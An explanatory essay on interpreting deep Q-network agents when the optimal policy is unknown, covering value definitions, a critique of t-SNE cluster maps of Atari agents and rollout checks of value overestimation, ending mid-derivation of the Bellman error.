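# Interpreting reinforcement-learning agents when the optimal policy is unknown: the problem of missing ground truth

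## What ground truth would mean for a reinforcement-learning agent

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward, without being shown the right moves. The agent acts, its surroundings (the environment) change, and it receives a number as its reward. A learning rule then adjusts the agent to prefer actions that lead to more reward. Researchers have trained agents this way to play backgammon, chess, Go and old video games, and to control robots.

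Many of these agents are neural networks whose behaviour depends on a very large number of learned weights. Interpretability research tries to work out what such an agent has learned and why it acts as it does. Checking the findings requires ground truth, meaning a correct answer to compare with an estimate, an action or an explanation. In most tasks worth giving to an agent, nobody has that answer. If the programmers had known the best way to play, they could often have programmed it directly instead of training an agent. "The correct answer" can also mean several things here, and distinguishing them requires a few definitions.

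### States, actions and values

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, gives the standard definitions. At each time step, the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the environment responds with a reward and a new state. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future, a condition called the Markov property. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

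The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run. The return at time t is the sum of the rewards from then on, with later rewards counted for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later and as 8.1 if two steps later. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

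A state does not have a return of its own, because what follows depends on chance and on what the agent does later. So the theory works with expected returns under a stated policy. The action value, or Q-value, of action a in state s under policy π is

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G_t \mid S_t = s,\ A_t = a,\ \text{then follow } \pi\,\right]$$

which is the average return of an agent that takes a now and follows π from then on.

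An optimal policy is one whose expected return, from every state, is at least as high as that of any other policy. When the states and actions are finite in number, at least one such policy exists. There may be several, but they all share the same action values, which go by the symbol Q*. Anyone who has Q* can act optimally without planning at all, by taking in each state an action with the highest Q*. The values also satisfy a consistency condition, the Bellman optimality equation:

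$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(S_{t+1},a') \mid S_t = s,\ A_t = a\,\right]$$

In words, an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The equation for Qπ is the same except that it averages over the actions π would take instead of taking the maximum over a′.

### Two states, two right answers

A small game shows how much that difference matters. In state A, the agent can stop, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the game, or continue to state B for no reward. In B, it can finish for a reward of 2 or quit for a reward of 0, and either action ends the game. The discount factor is 0.9.

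The values are easiest to calculate backward from B. No choices follow B, so its two actions are worth their immediate rewards, 2 and 0. In A, stopping is worth 1. Going on is worth 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, because an optimal agent will take the better action when it reaches B. The optimal policy is to go on and then finish.

An agent that chooses its action in B by tossing a coin gets an average reward of 1 there, so going on from A is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Stopping still gives a reward of 1, so it is now the better choice.

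| State and action | Q* | Qπ (coin toss in B) |
|---|---|---|
| A: stop | 1 | 1 |
| A: go on | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| B: finish | 2 | 2 |
| B: quit | 0 | 0 |

Both columns are correct, and they recommend opposite actions in A. If the agent finishes in B with probability p, going on is worth 1.8p, which beats stopping only when p is above 5/9. Making the coin-tossing agent go on, as Q* recommends, would therefore lower its average return unless it also stopped tossing coins. The Qπ values in the right column hold only for the current policy. Suppose the agent switches to the action with the highest Qπ in each state. It will then stop in A and finish in B. But an agent that reliably finishes in B can expect 1.8 from going on, so the next revision reverses the choice in A, although nothing about A has changed.

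Sutton and Barto's chapter has a larger example, a grid of 25 cells with γ = 0.9. Leaving one special cell gives a reward of 10 and moves the agent four cells down. For an agent that moves at random, that cell is worth 8.8, less than the immediate reward, because the agent will probably run into the edge of the grid after the move and receive a penalty. Under an optimal policy, the cell is worth 24.4. The agent walks the four steps back and collects the reward again every five steps, so the cell's value v satisfies v = 10 + 0.9⁵v.

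### How a DQN learns its estimates

The deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that researchers train to estimate Q*. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues introduced it in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), on games for the Atari 2600, a home console of 1977. In the later version that van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, set out, the network has about 1.5 million weights. It takes the last four frames of the screen as input and puts out one number for each action, and the agent plays the action with the highest number, apart from some random moves during training. The program stores each step it has observed: state, action, reward, next state. To train, it draws stored steps at random, which breaks up the strong correlation between neighbouring frames, and computes for each a target

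$$Y = R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a} Q(S_{t+1}, a;\ \theta^-)$$

It then adjusts the weights to bring the network's estimate closer to that target. The symbol θ⁻ stands for an older copy of the weights, which the program refreshes only periodically. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that using this copy keeps the target from shifting with every adjustment. Performance deteriorated severely without the store of past steps, according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, a post on the 2015 version.

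The target is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with the network's own estimates in place of Q*, so training never uses the true values of Q*. In the two-state game, if all the network's estimates start at zero, the target is 0.9 × 0 = 0 the first time the agent goes on from A. The target for going on rises towards 1.8 only as the estimate for finishing rises towards 2. If training ended with the estimate for finishing at 1, going on would look worth 0.9 and the agent would stop in A. DQNs are also prone to overestimation, because taking the maximum over noisy estimates tends to select ones that are too high.

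### Best action, likely result, actual cause

An observer who sees the coin-tossing agent stop in A can use Q* to check whether stopping was the best action. It was not, because stopping has a value of 1 and another action has a value of 1.8. The observer has to compare these values rather than check whether a particular optimal policy would have made the same move, because two actions can tie for the highest Q*. Either action is then correct, so an agent can depart from a given optimal policy without making a mistake.

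The observer may instead want to know how well this agent will do from here. That calls for Qπ, which is far easier to get because one can estimate it by running the agent. One puts the agent in the state, makes it take the action, lets it continue under its own policy, and adds up the discounted rewards. The average over many such runs, called rollouts, converges on Qπ. Van Hasselt and colleagues use "ground truth" in this sense for a DQN, meaning the returns that the trained agent earned when they ran it.

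Estimating expected return from rollouts can require many repetitions. If the coin-tosser goes on from A, a single rollout returns either 1.8 or 0, never the mean of 0.9. The standard deviation is 0.9, so it takes about 320 rollouts to bring the standard error down to 0.05, which is half the gap between going on and stopping. The method also requires resetting the environment to the chosen state, which a simulator usually allows and the physical world does not.

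These two standards are easy to confuse for a DQN because its training aims at Q* while rollouts measure Qπ. For example, a network might estimate the value of continuing from A at 1.8, while the agent then fails at B half the time and earns 0.9 on average. The estimate matches Q* exactly but is twice the agent's own average return. If the network had the correct Q* in every state and the agent always chose the highest-valued action, the agent would play optimally and Qπ would equal Q*. The mismatch therefore means that there is an error somewhere or that the agent makes some random moves. In this example, the fault is at B, although the discrepancy appears at A.

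A separate question is what in the agent produced the action. The coin-tosser may have stopped because it estimates the value of going on at 0.9, because it has a fixed rule to stop whenever it can, or because it reacted to some detail on the screen unrelated to reward. No table of values, optimal or otherwise, can distinguish between these explanations. That requires a true account of the agent's own computation. For a neural network, such an account is in one sense always available, since anyone with the weights can list every multiplication, but a list of 1.5 million numbers explains nothing to a person. People want a much shorter description that is still true of the network, so that it correctly predicts what the agent would do in different circumstances.

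### Where Q* can be computed and where it cannot

The Bellman optimality equation is a system of equations, one for each pair of state and action, and in a finite problem with discounting it has exactly one solution. A computer can solve it immediately for the grid of 25 cells. Mazes are nearly as easy to solve. In *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) study mazes of rectangular obstacles on an unbounded grid, where every step costs 1 until the agent reaches the goal. They prove that in two dimensions it is enough to consider the points where the extended edges of the obstacles and the lines through the goal cross. Ten obstacles give at most 21 × 21 = 441 such points. Dijkstra's algorithm, which works outward from the goal and marks each point with its shortest distance, then yields an optimal policy, so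 an experimenter can check whether each of an agent's moves is optimal.

According to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, an exact solution requires accurate knowledge of the environment's dynamics, states that have the Markov property, and enough computing power to finish the calculation. Backgammon meets the first two conditions, but it has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated that solving it would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their day. The rules of chess are also fully known, but computing its optimal moves is infeasible except in simplified endgames. Some smaller games have been solved completely.

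Atari games look at first as though they should be easier, because the console's working memory holds only 128 bytes, or 1024 bits. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the software most researchers use to run these games, gives this figure, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) repeats it. In *Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games*, Nelson (2021) argues that those 128 bytes determine everything that can happen next in a one-player game, except in six games that use a rotating paddle, including Breakout and Pong, where the paddle's position is also needed. The screen alone gives less information. A single frame does not show which way a ball is moving, for example, and the DQN gets some of that missing information from a stack of four frames.

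So a joystick game has at most $2^{1024}$ states, a number of 309 digits. This bound is loose, since the game can never reach most patterns of bits, and on its own it does not prove that any game is beyond solving. Nelson's counts from actual games are better evidence. He listed every distinct state that any sequence of inputs could reach, frame by frame from the start, and stopped each game once the total passed a million, which took an average of about 50 minutes on one processor core. The number of states grew slowly by the standards of board games, because many inputs have no effect or lead to the same state. The median game had only 1.19 new states for each old one per frame. But the growth compounds. Nelson's figure for Breakout is 1.30, and by his formula the count passes a million after some 48 frames, which is less than a second of play at 60 frames a second. In Pong, at 1.06, it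 takes about three seconds. Both times are a small fraction of a full game, which lasts minutes.

Without Q*, researchers fell back on people as the yardstick. Google Research's post scores the 2015 DQN on a scale where random play counts as 0 per cent and a professional games tester as 100:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{DQN score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

*Learning to Play* reports that the 2013 version played better than an expert human at Breakout, Enduro and Pong, and far worse at Seaquest and Space Invaders. Comparing agents with a human expert ranks them well enough, but it doesn't measure how far the best agent is from perfect play or how good any single move is.

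### A correct action and a correct explanation

Knowing Q* would not be enough to check explanations of an agent's behaviour. Image classifiers have the same problem, although they have the correct answers that agents lack. Every image in the test set has a label, which can be used to check the classifier's output but not an explanation of why the network produced it. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, an explanation that marks the hull as the decisive region will look right but be false.

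Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* that people often make this mistake with image classifiers, judging an explanation to be good if it picks out the "correct" region, whether or not the model used it. They also give an example where intuition doesn't suggest a correct explanation. They applied four well-known explanation methods to a single positive prediction from a neural network that predicts diabetes from medical measurements. According to one method, the patient's body mass index counted against diabetes, and according to another it counted in favour. Knowing whether the patient had diabetes would not help anyone choose between them.

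In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish two kinds of ground truth for a classifier: which features determine the label in the world, and which features influenced the model's prediction. An explanation of the model should be judged against the second, even if the model was wrong to rely on those features. They add that an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs very well and still misdescribe how the model arrives at them.

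Their remedy is to build data in which one can remove a component cleanly and see what changes. They start from earlier work on artificial pictures of birds, put together from parts such as beaks and wings. If f(x) is the model's output for a picture and f(x without part j) its output once the part is gone, then the importance of the part is the difference

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \text{ without part } j)$$

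and one can compare any explanation with these numbers. Nine widely used methods showed significant limitations when the three researchers tested them on images, tables and time series built on this principle.

Rawal and colleagues distrust tests that alter the input. They argue that an altered input is often unlike any real one, so the model's response to it need not show how the model handled the original. Such tests may also give better scores to explanation methods that themselves rely on alterations. They prefer to measure how well the features named in an explanation predict the model's output on real data. This avoids unrealistic inputs, but if two features always occur together, both predict the output equally well, even when the model uses only one of them. Artificial data avoid much of the objection to altered inputs, because the experimenter can make wingless birds as ordinary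 in the data as any other picture, but the results are then established only for artificial birds. Researchers who study game-playing agents are better placed than most in this respect, because a simulator often lets them change the game itself as well as the picture of it.

Even if the optimal policy for a task were known and an agent followed it exactly, an explanation of the agent's actions could still be false. In the two-state game, suppose the right-hand button means "go on" in A and "finish" in B. An agent that compares the values of its options will press right in both states, and so will an agent whose whole policy is to press the right-hand button. Both are optimal in every state, so Q* cannot be used to distinguish them. If the buttons in B are swapped and both agents see the new labels, the agent that compares values still earns 2 there, while the other earns nothing. The button-presser's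 original actions were correct, but it would be false to say it chose them because it understood the rewards. An explanation can also be true when the action is wrong. "It stops in A because it expects only 0.9 from going on" may be a true explanation of the coin-tosser's choice, even though that choice is wrong by the standard of Q*.

With real agents, the fault may stay hidden as long as the test resembles the training. Agents can learn shortcuts or goals that their designers did not intend, and these can be hard to spot (Kohler, Delfosse et al., 2024, *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*). Sutton and Barto think that even TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's exceptionally skilled backgammon program, might choose badly in a large fraction of all positions, namely those that never come up in games against experts.

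The optimal policy also does not determine how an agent computes it. Mansour and colleagues write two optimal policies for the same maze as decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no tests on the agent's position. One tree is much deeper than the other, but both bring the agent to the goal in the fewest possible steps, so we cannot tell from the length of its path which tree it follows. They also prove that a simple optimal policy exists for every such maze, which helps anyone designing an agent from scratch but is not evidence that a network trained on the maze has found that policy.

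Agents are also harder to explain because the reason for an action may be a position several moves ahead that has not arisen yet, a problem that classifiers mostly don't have. As Kohler and colleagues observe, a map of important pixels shows where the network is sensitive but not why. Most research has not focused on sequences of moves. In Saulières (2026), *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, 176 works explain a policy as a whole, 90 explain single actions, and 13 explain a sequence of moves.

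Saulières also found that, of the 238 papers squarely within the field, only 55 compare their method with another method for explaining agents, and only 55 test it on users. He wants more of both, and he is surely right that an explanation nobody can use has failed. But users' saying that an explanation satisfies them is weak evidence that it is true, since the picture with the marked hull would satisfy them too. Having users predict what the agent will do in a changed game is a stronger test, because the agent's behaviour can prove their predictions wrong.

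## Mapping what a DQN has learned on three Atari games

By 2015 DQNs could outplay people at several Atari games, but people could learn what a DQN had learned almost only by watching it play. Most later attempts to map the internal workings of these agents start from *Graying the black box* by Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), a study of Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. It examines which situations a DQN treats as alike and how the agent moves from one kind to another. The full version combines a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) with two companions, *Visualizing Dynamics* by Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor (2016) and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models* by Baram, Zahavy and Mannor (2016).

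### From 512 numbers to a map

The three researchers trained a DQN on each game and then let it play, choosing 5 per cent of its moves at random. For each of 120,000 game states, they stored the screen image, the action, the reward, the network's value estimates and the activations of its last hidden layer. These 512 activations are the network's final representation of the state, and it calculates each action value as a weighted sum of them.

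Nobody can look at points in 512 dimensions. Zahavy and colleagues first compressed the data to 50 dimensions with a standard linear method and then to two or three with t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), a technique for drawing maps of complicated data. The DQN's designers had already published one such map in 2015. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out how the technique works. It first turns distances into degrees of neighbourliness. If $D_{ij}$ is the distance between the activations for states i and j, then j's closeness to i is

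$$p_{j|i} = \frac{1}{Z_i}\, e^{-D_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}$$

where $Z_i$ is the sum of the same exponential over all states other than i, so that the closeness figures for i add up to 1. The figure is nearly zero for distant points. The width $\sigma_i$ differs from point to point, so that each has about the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets that number, called the perplexity, and Baram and colleagues set it to 30. Averaging the two directions and rescaling gives one figure $p_{ij}$ for each pair. On the map, the corresponding figure $q_{ij}$ is proportional to $1/(1+d^2)$, where d is the distance between the two points on the page. The program then shifts the points around to reduce

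$$\sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

This sum is large when states that are neighbours in the network lie far apart on the map.

If the data contain well-separated clusters, t-SNE will usually show them. But clusters on the map do not imply well-separated clusters in the data, as Bergam and colleagues prove in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026). Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies every exponential in the formula by the same factor, which cancels, so the map does not change. Suppose points are a distance of 1 apart within clusters and 3 apart between them. Adding 1,000 to each squared distance makes these distances 31.64 and 31.76, which are almost equal, yet the map still shows two clean clusters. Detail inside a cluster can also disappear. In one of the paper's experiments, t-SNE correctly separated points from two opposite caps of a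 sphere in 20 dimensions but lost their arrangement within each cap. A cluster on a t-SNE map is therefore a good reason to look at the states in it, but the width of the gap around it is little evidence of how different those states are from the rest.

To find out what the clusters represented, Zahavy and colleagues wrote programs that extracted features from each screen, such as the position of the ball or the oxygen left in a submarine, and coloured the map by them. Clicking on a point brought up its screen, and arrows showed where the agent went next. This method requires someone who knows the game, and each game needs its own features.

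Some of these patterns are almost inevitable. Value estimates are weighted sums of the activations, so states with similar activations must have similar estimates. A map coloured by value will therefore show smooth patches whatever the agent has learned. Successive states also tend to appear close together, because they share most of the network's four-frame input. Patches of states with equal oxygen or equal numbers of rescued divers are more informative, because the method does not guarantee them.

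### Breakout: a tunnel and a bug

In Breakout the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against rows of bricks, earning points for each brick hit. Zahavy and colleagues explain that a good strategy is to dig a tunnel up one side so that the ball bounces around above the bricks, scoring with no risk that the paddle will miss it. On their map the DQN spends the early game in three clusters, which differ in the ball's position and direction. It stays in them until it has finished a tunnel on the left, and its value estimates rise as fewer bricks remain in the way. It then moves to a second group of clusters, in which the ball moves above or below the wall.

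They call the first group an option, or skill, meaning a stretch of behaviour with a definite beginning and end. The agent certainly digs tunnels on the left, but it is harder to tell whether the network contains anything like a separate tunnel-digging routine. Destroyed bricks do not come back, so any player who kept hitting the left side would pass through the same screens in the same order and never return to earlier ones. Mapping the same screens with an untrained network would help to separate the structure of the game from what the agent had learned.

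One cluster came from a bug in the emulator, the program that imitates the console. The bug sometimes let the ball through a tunnel that was still blocked. The DQN gave these states high values, similar to those of states with a finished tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues take this as a sign that the network represents how the game behaves as well as how it looks. The ball's position is also visible, so the evidence is only suggestive. Still, the case shows a weakness in using human knowledge of a game as the standard. Someone who knew only the official rules would mark the high values as a mistake, but they were reasonable in the game the agent was actually playing.

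The researchers were also wrong about the maximum score in Breakout. They give it as 896, which is correct for the arcade machine, with its eight rows of bricks. The Atari 2600 version has six rows, worth 432 points a screen, so the maximum over two screens is 864. That is both the human record and the score of the best agent in *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023).

### Seaquest: the missing divers

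In Seaquest, the player controls a submarine that shoots enemies and picks up divers while its oxygen runs down. Surfacing with six divers earns a large bonus, surfacing with one to five only refills the oxygen, and surfacing with none loses a life. The DQN scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts. Zahavy and colleagues used the map to find out why the DQN scored so much lower.

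The network's clusters divide mainly by oxygen level and by whether the submarine is carrying a diver, so the network does distinguish these situations. But its value estimates mostly follow the oxygen left and the number of enemies, and they don't rise when a diver is on board or within reach. The agent never went to the bottom of the screen or carried more than two divers. With a diver on board, it usually kept shooting until its oxygen was critically low and then went up to refill. Without one, it rose towards the surface, stopped short, and went on shooting instead of fetching the diver it needed.

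We can call this bad play without knowing Q*, because the rules require a diver for refilling and the agent's recorded play shows that it neglects to collect one. Why it neglects divers is less certain. Zahavy and colleagues also made saliency maps, and where one highlighted a diver while the agent was shooting at it, they concluded that the agent had mistaken the diver for an enemy. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) later criticised this claim as unfalsifiable. Their other explanation was that shooting earns reward immediately, while the bonus for divers comes only after six rescues. DQN training also clips every reward to between −1 and 1, so a 1,000-point rescue counts for no more than a 20-point enemy.

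The optimal policy for the clipped reward may not be optimal for the game's score, so an action can be right under one objective and wrong under the other. Comparing the DQN's scores with those of experts therefore evaluates it on a different objective from the one it was trained on.

Higher scores than the experts' are also possible. *Learnable Behavior Control* lists a human record of 999,999 for Seaquest and a score of 1,000,000 for its own agent. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) found that the median world record across the Atari games is about 4,400 per cent on the usual scale, where the professional tester's score is 100 per cent. *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) includes a Seaquest frame in which an improved DQN had collected all six divers, so the task was not beyond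 every DQN.

### Pacman, and two claims about wrong values

The version of Pacman in the study has two ghosts, small bricks worth 1 point and a bonus brick worth 5 in each corner. The DQN played it well. Each of its clusters corresponds to a particular pattern of remaining bricks and position of the agent, which collected the bonus bricks in a regular order: bottom left, top right, bottom right, top left. It also had a hiding place in the top-left corner. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that the agent learned a policy based on location, as one might for a maze. This is a fair description of the route, but it doesn't show how the agent would cope if it were pushed off that route. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that because the Atari emulator always produces the same result from the same actions, an agent can score highly by memorizing good sequences of actions.

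A bonus box worth 100 points sometimes appears in the maze, and the DQN gave a low value to states where the box was visible. The draft submitted to ICML took this as evidence that "the agent did not learn the right value function yet". A reviewer replied, in comments ICML has published, that reward clipping would affect the analysis because it makes the size of a reward almost irrelevant. The longer version attributes the same low value to clipping, which suggests it was a consequence of the training target rather than an error.

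The draft claimed that the network gave wrong values to the opening states of a game, and another reviewer asked how the researchers could tell. These states formed isolated clusters, probably because the program fills the missing earlier frames with zeros. The isolation is evidence that the network treats the opening differently, but showing that its values are wrong requires knowing the correct ones. The longer version repeats the claim and suggests filling the missing frames with copies of the first frame instead, but does not test this.

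The study's claim about score pixels has a similar gap. After a player clears the first screen of Breakout, an identical one appears with only the displayed score changed. The best agents of the time stopped at around 450 points, just past the first screen, and the saliency maps showed that the value estimates were sensitive to the digits. Zahavy and colleagues suspected that the network had come to depend on the score and so failed to recognise the new screen as the old one. They suggested training an agent that could not see the digits, which the reviewers would have liked them to do. One reviewer asked how they knew that the score, rather than some other object vanishing from the picture, had caused a split in the map. Another of their findings could also explain the low scores. When few bricks were left, the ball often fell into a repeating path that hit nothing. The Breakout agent in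 Baram and colleagues averaged only 293 points, so in a typical game it did not reach the second screen.

### Building the clusters and skills automatically

Baram and colleagues acknowledge that reading maps by eye is tedious and takes experience, and they say the earlier claim to have observed skills lacked "any quantitative evidence". To address this, they used a simplified model of the agent's behaviour, the Semi Aggregated Markov Decision Process (SAMDP).

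The model simplifies play by grouping similar states into clusters and treating all the moves the agent makes between entering one cluster and entering the next as a single skill. A game of thousands of moves becomes a sequence of transitions among some twenty clusters. To build the model, the program describes each state by its two map coordinates and the DQN's value estimate, then applies K-means, which places K centres among the points and assigns each point to the nearest. Standard K-means ignores time, but this version also considers the states up to w steps before and after, which makes a brief fluctuation less likely to split one stretch of play into several. Finally, the program counts how often the agent moves from each cluster to each other one and measures how long the passage takes and how much reward it brings.

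Zahavy and colleagues tested the method on a small grid world where they knew the right answer. The agent walks to a ball and back along overlapping routes, so clustering by position mixes the two journeys. When the researchers reflected the return journey onto separate coordinates, the clusters matched the skills they had trained the agent to use. This confirms that the method can recover skills from a suitable representation, but the researchers had supplied this one by hand. For Atari, the representation had to come from the DQN, and there was no list of true skills to compare with the clusters.

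They therefore built models with 15 to 25 clusters and windows of 1 to 7 steps, and chose among them by four criteria.

| Criterion | What it measures | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Value error | Relative difference between the model's values and the reference values | Agreement on value |
| Inertia | Squared distances from states to their cluster's centre | Compact clusters |
| Intensity factor | Steps that leave a cluster relative to steps that stay in it | Longer skills |
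| Entropy | Uncertainty about which cluster comes next | Few exits from each cluster |

For cluster i, with $|C_i|$ states and a probability $P_{ij}$ of moving to cluster j, the entropy is $-|C_i|\sum_j P_{ij}\log P_{ij}$. A cluster with a single exit contributes nothing, and one with two equally likely exits contributes 0.69 for each of its states. The program ranks the models on each criterion, takes the best few from every ranking, and lengthens these shortlists until one model appears on all four. The criteria conflict. In Breakout, for instance, a short window gave compact clusters but complicated transitions between them.

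The chosen Breakout model again contained the tunnel-digging skill and largely agreed with the clusters found by hand. This agreement shows that the hand-drawn boundaries were not arbitrary, but it does not independently confirm that the network works this way, because both results came from the same kind of t-SNE map. Baram and colleagues acknowledge that the skills depend on how the program groups the states and that the clustering's flaws affect them.

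### A value check without true values

Three of the four criteria reward simplicity. Only the value error compares the model with anything else. The model's value for each cluster is the reward from the next skill plus the discounted value of the cluster where that skill ends:

$$v_{\text{SAMDP}} = r + \gamma^k P\,v_{\text{SAMDP}}$$

where r holds the average rewards, P the transition probabilities and k the length of a skill. (Solving this gives $(I-\gamma^kP)^{-1}r$. All three papers print a plus sign in place of the minus, presumably a misprint.) The error is then

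$$\frac{\|v - v_{\text{SAMDP}}\|}{\|v\|}$$

In the definition, v is the true value of the agent's policy. But Zahavy and colleagues write that "the true value function v is unknown", so they substitute the DQN's own estimates, averaged over each cluster. Ben Zrihem and colleagues define the error from the start as a distance between two value estimates, which is a more accurate description.

Suppose the agent earns 5 on average from some cluster, but the DQN's estimate is 8. A model that correctly gives 5 has an error of 3/8, or 37.5 per cent, while one that wrongly gives 8 has an error of zero. The check therefore measures agreement with the agent, whether or not the agent is right. It is also easier to pass than it looks, because the value estimate was one of the three numbers used to form the clusters and the value error was one of the criteria used to select the model.

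They found the two sets of values "very similar", and this agreement is still informative because the model's rewards and transitions come from recorded play. A DQN whose estimates bore no relation to its results would probably have failed to match the model. But when the two disagree, the check cannot show whether the model or the DQN is wrong. Rollouts could also have estimated the missing values, since v is defined for the agent's own policy.

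The researchers also built 10,000 models with random clusters, and none scored better than the chosen one on any of the four criteria. One of the four is the value error, so this test still relies partly on the DQN's own estimates. The test rules out chance, but it is easy to pass because random clusters scatter successive moments of play across the whole model. Almost any method that kept neighbouring states together would have beaten them.

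Another test compares the model with points earned in the games instead of with the DQN's estimates, although the clusters still depend on those estimates. For each cluster, the researchers used the model to work out the best next cluster. In most clusters, the agent scored more in games where it made that move more often. The researchers also worked out the best moves from one part of the data and found that these resembled the transitions in the highest-scoring games of the other part more than those in the lowest-scoring games. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because it uses real rewards and, in the split version, games that were not used to work out the moves. It supports the model as a summary of which routes go with good results, but it does not establish that the routes cause the good results, since an agent that dies early will both miss the good routes and score little.

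In the last test, an "eject button", the program followed 60 new games and stopped any that began to look more like the worst earlier games than the best. Baram and colleagues report these averages:

| Game | All games | Games not stopped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 293 | 400 | +36% |
| Seaquest | 5,641 | 6,780 | +20% |
| Pacman | 230 | 241 | +4.7% |

The agent played no better than before. The performance gain they report comes from leaving the games that the program stopped out of the second average, and nobody took over those games. The table does show that the model can pick out some bad games while they are still going on, which would be useful if a better player were available to step in.

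In Zahavy and colleagues' own results, the Seaquest network also sorted its states into clusters with recognisable skills, but it scored a twentieth of what experts did. This casts doubt on their further claim that the structure they found explains the success of DQNs.

### Later maps

Saulières lists this work under the visualisation of latent spaces, the internal descriptions a network computes from its input. Two later studies tried to make the clusters depend less on t-SNE by building the clustering into the network.

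Annasamy and Sycara (2019), in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, gave their DQN a set of learned reference points for each action, each point with a fixed value. The network computes an action's value from how closely the current state matches those points. On a t-SNE map, its states formed well-formed clusters, while those of an ordinary Double DQN playing Ms. Pac-Man did not separate easily. They also trained the network to turn the reference points back into pictures, many of which showed yellow blobs where Pacman might be. To test the pictures, they chose actions by comparing the current screen with them, and these choices matched the agent's in at most 31 per cent of cases. They concluded that the network's features were "extremely shallow" and that it easily overfitted to the paths it had seen in training, a less favourable conclusion than the one reached in 2016.

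Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, object that in an Atari game with fixed scenery, states that mean the same thing also look the same, so the maps cannot show whether the network groups states by meaning or by appearance. They used Procgen, a set of games that generates new levels with different layouts. They also found that a t-SNE map of the same agent changed drastically when they changed the random seed or halved the number of states. They replaced t-SNE with a small network, trained alongside the agent, that handles both projection and clustering and produces the same map every time once trained.

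Zhang and colleagues' clusters grouped scenes that looked different but called for similar behaviour, and 15 human evaluators mostly agreed with statements about how interpretable the clusters were. This partly answers the objection about pixels. But the clustering module also influences the agent's training, and Zhang and colleagues say that it makes the clusters in the agent's features denser. A t-SNE map of the ordinary agent they trained without the module showed no clear clusters.

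## Checking a DQN's value estimates by playing the games out

Zahavy and colleagues needed the true value of their agent's policy but used the DQN's own estimates instead. Van Hasselt and colleagues had already measured true values for other DQNs by letting the trained agents play and adding up the rewards. In all 49 Atari games they tested, the DQN predicted more reward than it went on to collect.

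### From recorded rewards to true values

A single recorded game gives a return for every state the agent passed through. The calculation runs backward from the last step, because the return at any moment is the next reward plus the discounted return that follows it. Suppose the agent makes three moves, receives rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and the game ends. With γ = 0.99, the discount factor in these experiments, the returns from the three states are 0.9801, 0.99 and 1. If the network predicted 1.2, 1.1 and 1 for the actions it took, its errors were about 0.22, 0.11 and 0, an average overestimation of 0.11. Over N recorded steps, the measure is

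$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\bigl(Q(S_t,A_t;\theta) - G_t\bigr)$$

and a negative result means underestimation.

The comparison is fair only if predictions and returns refer to the same rewards and the same policy. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, therefore count the clipped rewards used in training and let the agent play its highest-valued action in all but about one move in a thousand. When a game reaches the time limit of 27,000 steps, or half an hour of play, the rewards that would have followed are unknown, so they add the network's own estimate at the final state. The return then depends slightly on the estimates it is meant to test. At γ = 0.99, a reward 459 steps away counts for only 1 per cent of its value, so the added estimate matters only in about the last half-minute.

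An average over many states is also easier to measure than the value of any one state. A single return can be far from Qπ, but over thousands of states the random differences tend to cancel. The network's own errors can cancel too. A network whose estimates are 5 too high in half the states and 5 too low in the other half has an average overestimation of zero.

For a finished agent, the check is cheap. An evaluation of 125,000 steps, the length in both studies, is about 2.3 hours of game time, and training takes 400 times as many steps. (Failures that happen once in many thousands of games would need far longer evaluations.)

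### Consistent estimates can still be wrong

It would be cheaper still to skip the rollouts and check whether the network's estimates satisfy the Bellman equation for the agent's policy. The difference between the two sides of the equation is called the Bellman error. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show that it is a poor substitute. Let Δ be the error in an estimate, Q − Qπ. The true values satisfy the equation exactly, so they drop out and only the errors remain:

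$$\text{Bellman error}(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(s',a')\right]$$

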